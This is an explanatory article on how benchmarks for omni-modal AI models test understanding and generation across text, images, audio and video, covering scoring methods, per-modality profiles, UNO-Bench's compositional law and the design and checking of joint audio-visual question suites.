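# Capability benchmarks for omni-modal models: how they test understanding and generation, and what their scores show

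## What omni-modal models are and what a benchmark for them consists of

An omni-modal model is an AI model that processes text, visuals and audio in one system, and may also generate some of them. Each kind of input or output, such as text, image, audio or video, is called a modality. A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers run on many models to compare them. Benchmarks for omni-modal models range from multiple-choice questions about a film clip to instructions for making a new clip, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the models had to do.

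Most of these models have a language model at their centre. Neural networks called encoders turn pictures and sound into lists of numbers, which the language model takes in as tokens, the units it also uses for text. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, one audio token covers about 160 milliseconds, and written timestamps mark when each frame and each sound occurred, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026). A model that also generates media needs other parts to produce it from the language model's output. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025), from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, describes a language model whose control tokens steer one network that synthesises speech and another that makes and edits images.

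### Models that understand and models that also generate

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts text, images, audio and video and gives back only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). It therefore does understanding tasks, which in this field means simply tasks with media in and text out, such as answering a question or writing a caption. Gemini Omni Flash accepts the same four modalities, but its output is video with sound, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026). That makes it a unified model: one that both understands and generates a modality other than text. (In most unified models that modality is the image.)

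Speech output makes the distinction between understanding and generation less clear. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash can answer aloud, but the Qwen Team scored its audio skills entirely on written answers. The most general kind of omni-modal model would be any-to-any, able to accept and produce any mix of modalities. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* promises a model that can "create anything from any input", but the first release produced only video, with image and audio output planned for later. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* attributes the slow progress towards such models to a tension between deep understanding and high-quality generation. It notes that many systems are good at only one of the two, and that those good at generation often handle few modalities.

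Researchers use "omni-modal" both for models that understand several modalities and for models that also generate them. *OmniFocus* (2026) applies the term to models that "unify visual, auditory, and textual understanding within a single backbone". *OmniPack* (2026) says the leading examples offer "unified multimodal understanding and generation". Both papers propose ways to shorten the token sequences that sound and video produce, and both name GPT-4o and Gemini as examples, so the two descriptions are applied to the same systems. Other papers define the term by input alone. *OmniSIFT* (2026), for example, distinguishes omni-modal models from ordinary video models by their ability to take in sound as well.

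The term is used loosely in evaluation too. *LVOmniBench* (2026) tests how well models understand long recordings with sound, while *Omni-Judge* (2026) examines whether an omni-modal model can score video and sound that models generate from text prompts. The evaluations listed for two models with "Omni" in their names differ even more, with no task in common. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports testing its model on reading documents, operating graphical interfaces, following long videos and holding spoken exchanges. Google DeepMind planned to evaluate Gemini Omni Flash on making video with sound from text, an image or reference material, on editing video, and on making images.

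### The five parts of a benchmark

**Inputs.** A benchmark supplies media files and written instructions, but two models can receive different versions of the same file. Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni normally samples one frame per second of video, so a ten-second clip becomes about ten stills, which may not capture a person's quick glance. The inputs a tester can use may also depend on the platform. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists audio as unsupported, although the model card of the original Gemini Omni Flash includes audio among its inputs. A tester using Google Cloud could not send the model a sound file.

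**Task form** is what the model must do with the inputs. Tasks can involve understanding, generation of an image, speech, sound or video, or editing, in which the model must change a given image, sound or video as instructed and leave the rest alone. Task form also includes small choices of wording. For example, when the Qwen Team tested rival models on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, it ran them with and without an instruction about how to format the answer and kept the higher score.

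A **reference answer** records what is right. It can be the letter of a multiple-choice option, a transcript, a sample caption or a list of facts. Some reference answers are wrong, and the Qwen Team corrected a small number in MathVision by hand before it reported scores. Many generation tasks have no single right output, so their benchmarks use a list of requirements instead.

The **scoring rule** turns an output into a number, usually by comparing it with the reference answer. Scoring can range from simply matching the letter of a multiple-choice answer to having another model judge the output.

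**Combining the item scores.** The method used for this last step can reverse a ranking. On ClawEval-MM, a test of agents on visual tasks, the Qwen Team scored three tries at every task. If one success in three counts as a pass, Qwen3.8-Flash beats Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash 64.4 to 60.4. If all three scores are averaged, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash wins 61.9 to 60.4. (Its average can exceed its pass rate only if tries that don't pass still earn partial credit.) Both methods are valid, but the first rewards a model that succeeds occasionally, while the second rewards one that does fairly well every time. A third method is to count wins. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* reports that its model beat an older Qwen model on more than 50 of 76 benchmarks, but this count doesn't show how large the wins and losses were.

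A set of tasks, reference answers and scoring rules that its makers publish as one benchmark is a suite.

### One clip, four tasks

A ten-second clip might show a child on a kitchen floor who picks up a red block, looks up, and then drinks from a cup. Just before the child looks up, a dog barks off screen, but it never appears. Benchmark designers could write at least four different test items about this clip.

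| Task | Input | Instruction | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | Clip and question | What does the child do right after the dog barks? (A) Looks up (B) Picks up a block (C) Drinks from a cup (D) Stands up | The letter A |
| Caption task | Clip | Describe what happens, including what you can hear. | Any wording that has the child, the bark and the look in the right order, and puts no dog in the picture |
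| Generation prompt | Text only | Make a ten-second video with sound. A child plays on a kitchen floor. A dog that never appears barks, and the child looks up. | Any ten-second video with a child in a kitchen, an audible bark, no visible dog, and a look that follows the bark |
| Editing instruction | Clip and text | Replace the bark with a doorbell and keep everything else the same. | A doorbell where the bark was, no bark left over, and the rest of the clip unchanged |

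The first item is a joint question, which its writer intends to be answerable only by combining evidence from two or more modalities. A model needs the sound to find the right moment and the picture to see what the child does then. However, a model may still get the question right without both. The child does three of the four things listed, so a model that sees the clip without its sound can rule out D and guess among the rest. Someone who had neither seen nor heard the clip might well pick A, because they would expect a child to look up when a dog barks. A single-modality shortcut is a way to answer a joint question from one modality or from its text alone. A visual-only test measures how many joint questions models still get right without the audio.

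The caption task has no options to guess from, but it is harder to score. A false caption, such as "A child plays with a dog in the kitchen", can share most of its content words with a good caption, while a correct one, such as "Startled by barking, a toddler glances up", can share very few. The scorer also has to decide whether leaving out the cup is an error.

The original clip is nearly useless as a reference for the generation prompt, because a video of a different child in a different kitchen could satisfy the prompt equally well. A video could also meet every condition in the prompt and still look terrible, so benchmarks of generation usually score visual or sound quality separately from how well the output follows the prompt.

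The original clip is useful again in the editing item, because most of it should survive. The item needs separate scores for preservation and for the requested change, since a model could get full marks on one and none on the other by returning the clip untouched or by making a new video with a doorbell in it. Real users give similar instructions. One sample prompt in Google's launch post begins "edit this keeping everything the same" and then asks for animated effects on a skateboard. In May 2026, Google DeepMind listed complete consistency throughout edits among the remaining limitations of Gemini Omni Flash. Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash in November. It makes clips of up to 15 seconds and accepts changes turn by turn, with a promise to preserve whatever the user does not want changed (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

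A fifth item could ask a model to watch the clip and generate the next ten seconds. That would be a coupled task, in which either understanding or generation depends on the other. A continuation that showed a cat at the door would fail even if it looked good.

### Kinds of score

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It needs to be read against the chance level, the score to expect from random guessing, which is 25% with four options. Suppose that a model knows a fraction $p$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the others. Its expected accuracy is

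$$p + \frac{1-p}{4},$$

so an accuracy of 40% corresponds to knowing only 20% of the answers. Real models seldom guess blindly. They rule out silly options, as in the question about the dog, and this raises the score that they can reach without the evidence.

For speech the usual measure is the word error rate. A program lines up the model's transcript with the correct one and counts the fewest changes that would turn the correct transcript into the model's:

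$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the model replaced (substitutions), $D$ the number it left out (deletions), $I$ the number it added (insertions), and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker said "a dog barks and the child looks up" and the model wrote "a dog parks and child looks up now", the model made one error of each type. The correct transcript has eight words, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% if the model adds enough words.

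Lower scores are better on this measure, unlike on most others. On the meeting recordings in WenetSpeech, a Chinese speech collection, the Qwen Team reported 4.6% for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, 16.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 42.6% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The measure also works for speech produced by a model. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and the tester compares the transcript with the text the model had to read out. A flat, robotic voice can get a perfect score because only the words count.

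Pictures and sounds have no words to line up, so many benchmarks compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder computes from an image, a sentence or a sound. Training pushes the encoder to give similar lists to things with similar content, so that a photograph of a dog lands near the phrase "a photograph of a dog". The common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

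$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more alike. The method takes little compute and needs only the prompt, not a reference video. It is also imprecise. A video that shows the barking dog may well score higher against the generation prompt above than one that keeps the dog out of the frame, although the prompt forbids showing it.

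A judge model, which testers use to score another model's output, can take account of such a condition. Testers normally give it the output, a set of criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and ask for a rating or a verdict. This is routine even for text. The Qwen Team, for example, used GPT-4o to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. A judge model for the dog video would have to process sound as well as images, which is why there is interest in omni-modal judges. How closely they agree with human viewers is disputed.

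The remaining option is to ask people, who typically compare two outputs for the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose the better one. The result is a win rate or, on many public leaderboards, a rating under Elo, a chess rating system in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Human preferences are slow and expensive to collect. They are also relative, so one video can rank above another when both have the dog in the frame.

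Researchers who build these benchmarks disagree about what to test. There are five main views of what a benchmark should cover: each modality separately; questions that need both sight and sound; the descriptions that models write; the images, speech and video that models produce; or understanding and generation in one suite. Researchers also disagree about whether the questions really need every modality, whether a right answer shows which evidence the model used, whether automatic scorers agree with people, whether understanding and generation support each other, and whether models tested on different benchmarks can be compared.

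## The case for testing each modality separately

Most developers test an omni-modal model with benchmarks that other researchers built, each for a single modality. They run the model through tests of text, images, silent video, speech and music, add tests of whatever media it can produce, and publish the scores side by side as a profile of the model. Someone who needs a transcription tool can then read only the word error rates.

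### What developers run

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives results on about 70 benchmarks for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, a model from an earlier generation than Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash.

| Input | Output | Benchmarks | What they cover | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 14 | Knowledge, mathematics, coding, tool use | A Qwen3.5 model without audio |
| Images or silent video | Text | 29 | Charts, diagrams, medical images, long videos | The same Qwen3.5 model |
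| Audio | Text | 16 | Transcription, translation, music, spoken dialogue | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Video with sound | Text | 8 | Questions, captions, tool use | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Text and a voice sample | Speech | 4 | Reading aloud, in up to 29 languages | Mostly dedicated speech synthesisers |

Only eight of these benchmarks give the model visual and audio input together. The team reports a much higher headline figure of 215 subtasks and benchmarks for audio and audio-visual skills alone, because it counts many languages separately.

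*Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* lists 85 benchmarks, including tests of image generation, editing and restoration (such as removing rain from a photograph). Four of them test understanding of sight and sound together, and three more pair a spoken question with a picture or video.

The comparison column matters as much as the scores. No single rival appears in every row, so a reader can't compare Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus with any one model across the whole table. The Qwen Team also reports that its model had the lowest word error rate in 22 of 29 languages when reading aloud. In nine of those 22, the only comparison was with the original recordings. For Hebrew, the speech recogniser got 16.2% of words wrong on the recordings and 7.9% on the model's speech. This is probably because the model's speech is cleaner and so easier to transcribe, not because it speaks better Hebrew than the people on the recordings.

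### Why keep the modalities apart

One reason to test each modality separately is that long-running benchmarks allow models to be compared over time. Researchers have used LibriSpeech, a set of recordings of English read aloud, since 2015. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives word error rates on its easier recordings of 1.74% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 1.22% for its successor, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus later reached 1.11%. A new joint benchmark has no earlier scores for comparison. But old tests become less useful over time. The latest improvement on LibriSpeech amounts to about one word in 900, and public questions leak into training data. When *UNO-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reworked part of MMBench, a popular image benchmark, with private material, the differences between models became clearer.

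Separate tests also allow omni-modal models to be compared with specialist models. A speech synthesiser and an omni-modal model can read the same sentences aloud, even though the synthesiser can't answer questions about a film clip. On a standard Chinese read-aloud test, CosyVoice 3 had an error rate of 0.71% and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus 0.99%, while in English the omni-modal model had the lower rate, 1.26% against 1.45%. In music, Qwen3-Omni identified the genre of 93.0% of recordings in one collection, compared with 87.9% for the best specialist. Specialists are still ahead in other areas, such as image editing, where the dedicated image model Qwen-Image scored 7.4 on GEdit-Bench and Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni scored 6.0.

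A profile can also help locate a weakness. Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni beat Ming-Lite-Omni-1.5 by 56.0 to 37.8 on spatial reasoning about video, but lost by 79.5 to 93.6 on questions about scanned documents. A single average would hide both results. Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni's developers blame the document score on a shortage of documents in the training data, which they can fix. The Qwen Team found a less obvious weakness in the version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons at length before it answers. It made nearly twice as many errors as the ordinary version on the easier LibriSpeech recordings (2.22% against 1.22%). The team concluded that long reasoning does not help with tasks that are mainly perception, and may lead the model to invent things.

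### Does adding a modality weaken the others?

The strongest argument for separate tests is that they can detect whether adding audio to a model makes it worse at text or vision tasks. A joint benchmark can't do this, because a model without audio can't be scored properly on it and so can't serve as a baseline. The Qwen Team used separate tests to support the bold claim that Qwen3-Omni performs "without any degradation relative to single-modal counterparts".

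To check the claim, the team trained three models of the same size: a text-only model, a vision model and an omni-modal model. The omni-modal model learned from the same text and pictures as the other two, plus recordings and videos with sound. The team kept the learning-rate schedules, the batch sizes and the number of passes through each modality's data the same. (It also describes the training compute as exactly matched. That is hard to square with the extra audio, unless it means the compute for each modality.)

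The first two rows below show how many scores rose or fell in this controlled experiment. The other rows compare released omni-modal models with Qwen models of the same generation that lack audio.

| Comparison | Skill | Omni-modal model higher | Equal | Omni-modal model lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, controlled experiment | Text | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Omni, controlled experiment | Images and video | 9 | 0 | 3 |
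| Qwen3-Omni, released | Text | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3-Omni with long reasoning, released | Text | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, released | Text | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, released | Images | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, released | Video | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The controlled experiment supports the claim fairly well. No text score fell by as much as a point, and the largest drop was 2.4 points, on a video test. Adding audio improved scores on college-level questions with pictures and on most tests of reading text in images. Adding pictures or sound did not measurably improve language skills.

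The team ran the experiment at only one model size, though, because of the cost. The experiment had no audio-only model, so it can't show whether training on vision makes a model worse at processing audio. It also tested base models, before the training that turns them into products.

The released models look worse. Nearly all the differences in text scores favor the text-only versions, and a few are large, although the Qwen Team calls the models' text skills "on par". On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, Qwen3-Omni scored 76.0 and its text-only counterpart 90.0. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the long-reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni scored 73.7 and its text-only counterpart 85.0. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost only 1.4 points on average on text, and its gains and losses on images roughly cancelled out. The 2026 report repeats the claim of no degradation based on such released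 models.

These later comparisons can't show that audio caused the losses, because the models may also differ in their later training. The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that adding audio doesn't have to weaken the text and vision skills of a base model of this size. The released omni-modal models still had slightly weaker text skills.

### UNO-Bench and the compositional law

If separate scores predicted joint ones, developers could skip most joint tests. UNO-Bench tests whether they do. Chen and colleagues, at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, first posted it as MMAO-Bench in October 2025. It has 1,250 joint questions and 2,480 questions about a single modality, all sorted into the same 44 task types so that the two sets of scores cover similar abilities. Many of the photos and videos are new, and people recorded the dialogue for the joint questions.

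The suite also reduces the number of questions needed to test each modality separately. Chen and colleagues grouped questions from 18 public benchmarks by which models got them right, then sampled from each group. Testing on a tenth of the questions produced almost the same ranking of models as the full set, with a rank correlation above 0.98.

They then looked for a formula that links the scores. They started from a general sum: something that audio skill contributes alone, something that visual skill contributes alone, an interaction between the two, and a baseline for guessing. If every question needs both modalities, a model with no skill in one of them can only guess, so the two solo contributions vanish. That leaves terms in which the scores multiply each other. Chen and colleagues chose the simplest version, with the same exponent for both modalities, and fitted it to nine models:

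$$P_{\text{joint}} \approx 1.0332\,(P_A \times P_V)^{2.1918} + 0.2422$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_V$ are a model's audio and visual scores as fractions, and $P_{\text{joint}}$ is its score on the multiple-choice joint questions. They call this formula the compositional law. Its last number is close to the 25% chance level, as it should be. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.976, so the formula accounts for about 98% of the variation in joint scores among the nine models.

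Because the exponent is greater than 1, the curve is flat for weak models and steep for strong ones. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 54.4% on audio and 42.7% on vision, and five more points on each would raise its predicted joint score by only 2.3 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 88.4% and 78.7%, the same improvement would add 13.6 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck in weak models and synergy in strong ones, and they interpret the steep part as a sign of emergence. A simpler possible explanation is that a typical question requires a model to get about two things right in the sound and two in the picture, and that its errors are independent. The joint score would then depend on roughly the square of the product of the audio and vision scores.

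The law is best treated as a description of nine models. Five of them scored between 27.8% and 32.6% on the joint questions, not far above chance, so the shape of the curve depends on the other four. The formula also fails at high scores. It predicts 100% on the joint questions for a model that scores about 93% on both modalities, and 128% for a model that is perfect on both. The derivation is also weak, because it justifies multiplying the scores only when they are small, and even then it gives an exponent of 1.

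Other formulas fit the same data better. One with separate exponents reaches an $R^2$ of 0.999, but its exponent for audio is −1.59, which would mean that better hearing lowers the joint score. Chen and colleagues reject it as overfitting, which seems right. But even a plain weighted sum gives audio a negative weight, and most of the alternatives give more weight to vision. It isn't possible to tell how much each skill contributes from nine models whose audio and visual scores mostly rise together. Some joint scores may partly reflect visual skill anyway. Chen and colleagues also say they have not tested the law on benchmarks with a different mix of abilities.

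### What separate scores leave out

One pair of models shows the limits of the law, and of any rule that predicts joint scores from separate ones.

| Model | Audio | Visual | Joint, multiple choice | Joint, predicted by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 79.4 | 63.3 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.7 | 62.8 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Qwen3-Omni is better than the other model at both hearing and sight, but worse at combining them. Any formula that predicts combined performance by giving credit for better hearing and better sight would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order. The gap in combined performance is small, but it also appears on UNO-Bench's harder joint questions, which have several steps and no answer options. Qwen3-Omni scores 37.1 on these, and the other model scores 38.6.

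In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the pictures in the joint questions with descriptions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-Omni then scored 42.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.1%. When they replaced the sound with text instead, the scores were 42.3% and 64.7%. Either change cut Gemini's lead from 29 points to about 22, which suggests that neither better image perception alone nor better audio perception alone explains most of the lead. They did not replace both at once, which would have been a cleaner test.

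A model's joint score can also change without any change in its underlying skills. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a procedure that makes a model perceive first and infer afterwards, with no further training. On OmniBench, which asks about an image paired with a sound, this raised OmniVinci's score by 11.5 points but Qwen3-Omni's by only one. OmniVinci evidently had abilities it did not use when it answered directly.

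Part of the difficulty may be recognising that a voice, a face and a name belong to the same person. *Cross-Modal Coreference Alignment* (2026) argues that the main bottleneck in current omni-modal models is a lack of reasoning habits for making such links. Most of the models tested did better after being given worked examples, which suggests that they could make the links but didn't do so by default. Separate tests miss this kind of failure because a model could identify the bark in the kitchen clip and list everything the child does, but still fail to identify which action followed the bark.

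A model can also fail when it has to combine abilities that work separately. Ming-Lite-Omni can read text aloud intelligibly, and it scored 58.4% on spoken questions about videos when it answered in writing. When it had to speak its answers to the same kind of question, it scored 0.03%, according to tests in *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni*. The cause might be a software fault rather than a lack of skill, but neither the reading test nor the written answers would have revealed the problem.

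## The case for questions that need sight and sound together

Separate scores for sight and sound can miss a model's failure to combine them. Many benchmark designers see combining them as the essence of omni-modal ability, and conclude that only questions that need both can test it. In *OmniBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) require the right answer to every item to depend on both the image and the sound. They criticize some earlier audio-visual datasets for letting a model work out answers from one modality. In *WorldSense*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver, who watches for road signs and obstacles while listening for horns and sirens. *AVI-Bench* (2026) applies the principle to perception as well as to understanding and reasoning, so even its simplest tasks require both sight and sound.

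### Five suites and what each one added

In OmniBench, Li and colleagues started with the simplest pairing, a still image and a sound of up to 30 seconds. Each of its 1,142 questions has four written options. In this format, the kitchen clip would become a photograph of the child looking up, a recording of the bark, and a question such as "Why is the child looking up?" Answering requires both the image and the sound, because the photograph shows no dog and the bark could come from any street. Besides the rule itself, the suite introduced a written rationale for each answer, explaining what the image and the sound each contribute.

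Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), who wrote *AV-Odyssey Bench*, suspected that models were bad at basic listening. They gave seven models pairs of sounds and asked which was louder. The quiet sound was at most 60 decibels and the loud one at least 70, yet the best model was right only 62% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. The best score on pitch was 58%. They therefore built their 4,555 problems around properties of sound, such as timbre, melody and direction, and used pictures or sound clips for some of the answer options. In one of the 26 tasks, the model watches a dance and picks the music that fits it. The options are recordings, so the model can't choose the one with the most plausible wording.

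WorldSense replaced the stills and short clips of earlier benchmarks with longer videos that have their own soundtracks. It has 1,662 videos, averaging 141 seconds, and 3,172 questions in 26 tasks that range from recognising sounds to explaining causes. In one sample video, a man holds a fruit. A model can identify the fruit from the picture, but it needs the sound to tell what the man is doing.

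*Daily-Omni* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on timing. Its 1,197 questions about 684 videos cover which events coincide, which came first and why something happened. The question about what the child does right after the bark is of this kind. One of the benchmark's sample questions requires the model to match speakers' voices to their gestures.

Li, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *OmniVideoBench*, writing as the NJU-LINK Team, wanted longer chains of evidence. Their 1,000 questions, of 13 types, cover 628 videos that last from a few seconds to about half an hour. One question asks where a poster hangs relative to the person who deployed something called "Culein-Anbar". The model has to find the poster, listen for the person who mentions the deployment, and look again to see where the two are. The poster is on the back wall, but Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the left one. The team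 wrote out such steps for every question, 5.68 on average, each with a single modality and a single piece of evidence. (Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EvaOmni*, base a whole benchmark on evidence.)

Other benchmarks differ in question design, language and video length. *JointAVBench* requires its questions to need both sight and sound, to cover several kinds of sound, and to span different numbers of scenes. *OmniEval* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses 285 Chinese and 525 English videos, and more than half of its 2,617 questions have no answer options. *LVOmniBench* uses videos of 10 to 90 minutes.

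### How researchers make a joint question

The first step in writing questions that need both sight and sound is choosing the media. If the picture and the sound give the same information, either one is enough to answer. The NJU-LINK Team therefore limited the number of news reports and documentaries, whose narration covers nearly everything on screen. It also left out videos with subtitles, which would let a model read the speech, and used only videos published after June 2024, which models were less likely to have seen in training.

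Hong and colleagues reduced about 8,000 videos to 1,662, partly by measuring how closely sound and picture correlate. But a close correlation can be a problem. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* that most labelled sounds in existing datasets come from visible objects, so a model can predict the sound from the picture. A dog barking off screen is therefore better material than one barking in the frame.

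WorldSense employed 80 annotators to write its questions, and OmniBench employed 16. Daily-Omni relied mostly on models. Gemini 2.0 Flash described the picture and the sound of each short video segment separately, then identified which events happened at the same time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, turned these descriptions into questions and answer options. When Zhou and colleagues checked the matched events in 100 videos by hand, over 90% were correct. The NJU-LINK Team prefers human writers, arguing that a model's abilities limit what its questions can test.

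Wrong options need as much care as the right one. To avoid options as easy to rule out as the child standing up in the kitchen item, the NJU-LINK Team required every wrong option to appear in the video. Options also had to match in length, tone and style. The team even defined a distance between two options, which is the number of units of meaning that they don't share:

$$d(o_i, o_j) = |S_i \,\triangle\, S_j|$$

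Here $S_i$ is the set of units in option $o_i$, and $\triangle$ denotes the units in exactly one of two sets. All the distances should be the same. Suppose the right answer is "the woman's red cup" and the wrong ones are "the woman's blue cup", "the man's red cup" and "the woman's red bowl". The right answer is at distance 2 from each of the others, but they are at distance 4 from one another. A model could find the right answer without the video by choosing the option most like the rest. If the options were four cups that differed only in colour, all the distances would be 2 and would not reveal the answer.

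The NJU-LINK Team then tested about 2,500 questions with some of the input missing. It first gave Gemini 2.0 Flash one modality at a time and deleted the questions that the model answered correctly with a plausible explanation. The annotators had set out to write questions that need both sight and sound, yet this test removed about 40% of them, leaving about 1,500. The team next had DeepSeek-V3.1 answer these from the text alone, and deleted or reworded the ones whose wording gave away the answer, which left 1,103. A final human check for wrong or ambiguous answers reduced the set to 1,000.

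Other teams filtered questions differently. Li and colleagues tested each question on LLaVA-1.6-34B, which accepts images but not audio, giving it the image, a transcript of the sound, or neither. They kept a question only if the model failed in all three cases. Hong and colleagues combined expert review with a check by Qwen2-VL, which also doesn't accept audio.

Gong and colleagues tested five vision models and four audio models on the questions, and removed only the 2.54% that all the vision models or all the audio models answered correctly. Removing every question that any of the nine models got right would have been too strict, because guessing alone would have eliminated more than 90% of the questions.

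The automatic filter that Zhou and colleagues used for Daily-Omni dropped only the questions that both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered without any media, about 47% of the candidates. A single annotator reviewed the rest in under 30 hours to decide whether each question really needed both sight and sound, and accepted about 30%. That implies roughly 4,000 questions at 27 seconds each, while the clips last 30 or 60 seconds. Several questions can share a clip, but this still seems very quick for such a difficult judgement.

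### Do the suites' own checks show that both are needed?

After building their suites, most teams ran models with one input missing. Chance level is 25% throughout.

| Suite | Model | Both inputs | Sound only | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniBench | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.9 | 27.9 | 26.1 |
| WorldSense | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.0 | 34.6 | 34.4 |
| Daily-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.1 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
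| Daily-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | 71.9 | 61.0 | 57.8 |
| OmniVideoBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.5 | not reported | 31.3 |

Every model scores lower with an input missing, so using both helps on these benchmarks. The teams that built them claim more than this. Zhou and colleagues conclude that high performance on Daily-Omni "strictly necessitates genuine multi-modal synergy", but many of its questions can be answered from the sound alone. Qwen3-Omni scored 61% that way, which corresponds to knowing 48% of the answers and guessing the rest. The picture also helps much more on some types of question than on others. Adding it to the sound raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78.9% to 81.9% on questions about why something happened, and from 46.6% to 73.8% on questions about which events coincide.

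The result also depends on which model is tested. Without sound, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.6% on Daily-Omni, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 56.1%. The newer model may handle missing audio poorly. Its low score doesn't show that the questions need sound, because the older model answered more than half of them correctly without it. The best single-modality score is therefore more informative than how far one model's score drops when sound or video is removed.

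By that standard, OmniBench looks weaker than the table suggests. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored close to chance with either input alone, but Li and colleagues also report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.1% from the image and one version of GPT-4o scored 47.6% from a transcript of the sound. Filtering with LLaVA could remove only the questions that LLaVA itself could answer by a shortcut. On WorldSense, GPT-4o scored 42.6% from silent frames, although Hong and colleagues say that removing either modality "results in failure".

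OmniVideoBench has the lowest picture-only scores. The NJU-LINK Team cites the drop in Gemini 2.0 Flash's score as evidence, but the team had used that model to filter the questions, so a low score was almost guaranteed. The result for Qwen2.5-VL-32B is better evidence, because that model was not used in the filtering and still scored only 31.8%. A stronger model might find more shortcuts. *OmniReasoning* (2026) reports a more demanding check, in which a model with both inputs has to beat the combined successes of its two single-input runs. Later audits have re-examined the older suites.

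### What the scores show

For each suite, the next table gives an early model score and the best model score that the suite's own paper reports. The newest model listed is Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

| Suite | First posted | Early score | Best score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniBench | September 2024 | 42.9 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 56.1 (Qwen2.5-Omni) | 63.2 |
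| AV-Odyssey | December 2024 | 34.5 (GPT-4o with captions of the sound) | 34.5 (the same) | not reported |
| WorldSense | February 2025 | 48.0 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 65.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | not reported |
| Daily-Omni | May 2025 | 67.8 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 73.6 (Qwen3-Omni with long reasoning) | not reported |
| OmniVideoBench | October 2025 | 58.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 61.8 (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 82.7 |

(For OmniBench, the best score is for a model that received the actual image and sound. GPT-4o did better, at 60.6%, when it read descriptions of both.)

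Very long videos were hard too. Gemini 3 Pro reached 65% on *LVOmniBench*, whose videos average about 34 minutes, while models with downloadable weights struggled to pass 35%.

OmniVideoBench is a better guide than OmniBench to the gap between models and people. On OmniBench, Qwen2.5-Omni scored only seven points below people, but the people were three musicians, and Li and colleagues mention time pressure and limited English as reasons for the musicians' modest score. Their agreement was also only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Since these educated people missed more than a third of the answers and often disagreed, some of the questions are probably ambiguous. On OmniVideoBench, ten people, two of them music experts, answered the questions with no time limit and beat the best model by 21 points.

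The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. The NJU-LINK Team lists Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at 47.5% on Daily-Omni, whereas the March 2026 revision of Daily-Omni lists it at 62.1%. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little if their scores come from different tables.

A good joint score may also depend less on hearing than it seems. About two thirds of the sounds in OmniBench and three quarters of those in OmniVideoBench are speech, and a transcript keeps much of what speech conveys. On WorldSense, GPT-4o scored 50.1% with silent frames and subtitles, slightly more than Gemini 1.5 Pro scored with the full soundtrack. But Gemini 1.5 Pro gained much more from the soundtrack than from subtitles (13.6 points against 4.9), so the sound contains useful information beyond the words. Music is harder than speech. On OmniVideoBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.7%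 on questions involving speech and 38.5% on those involving music.

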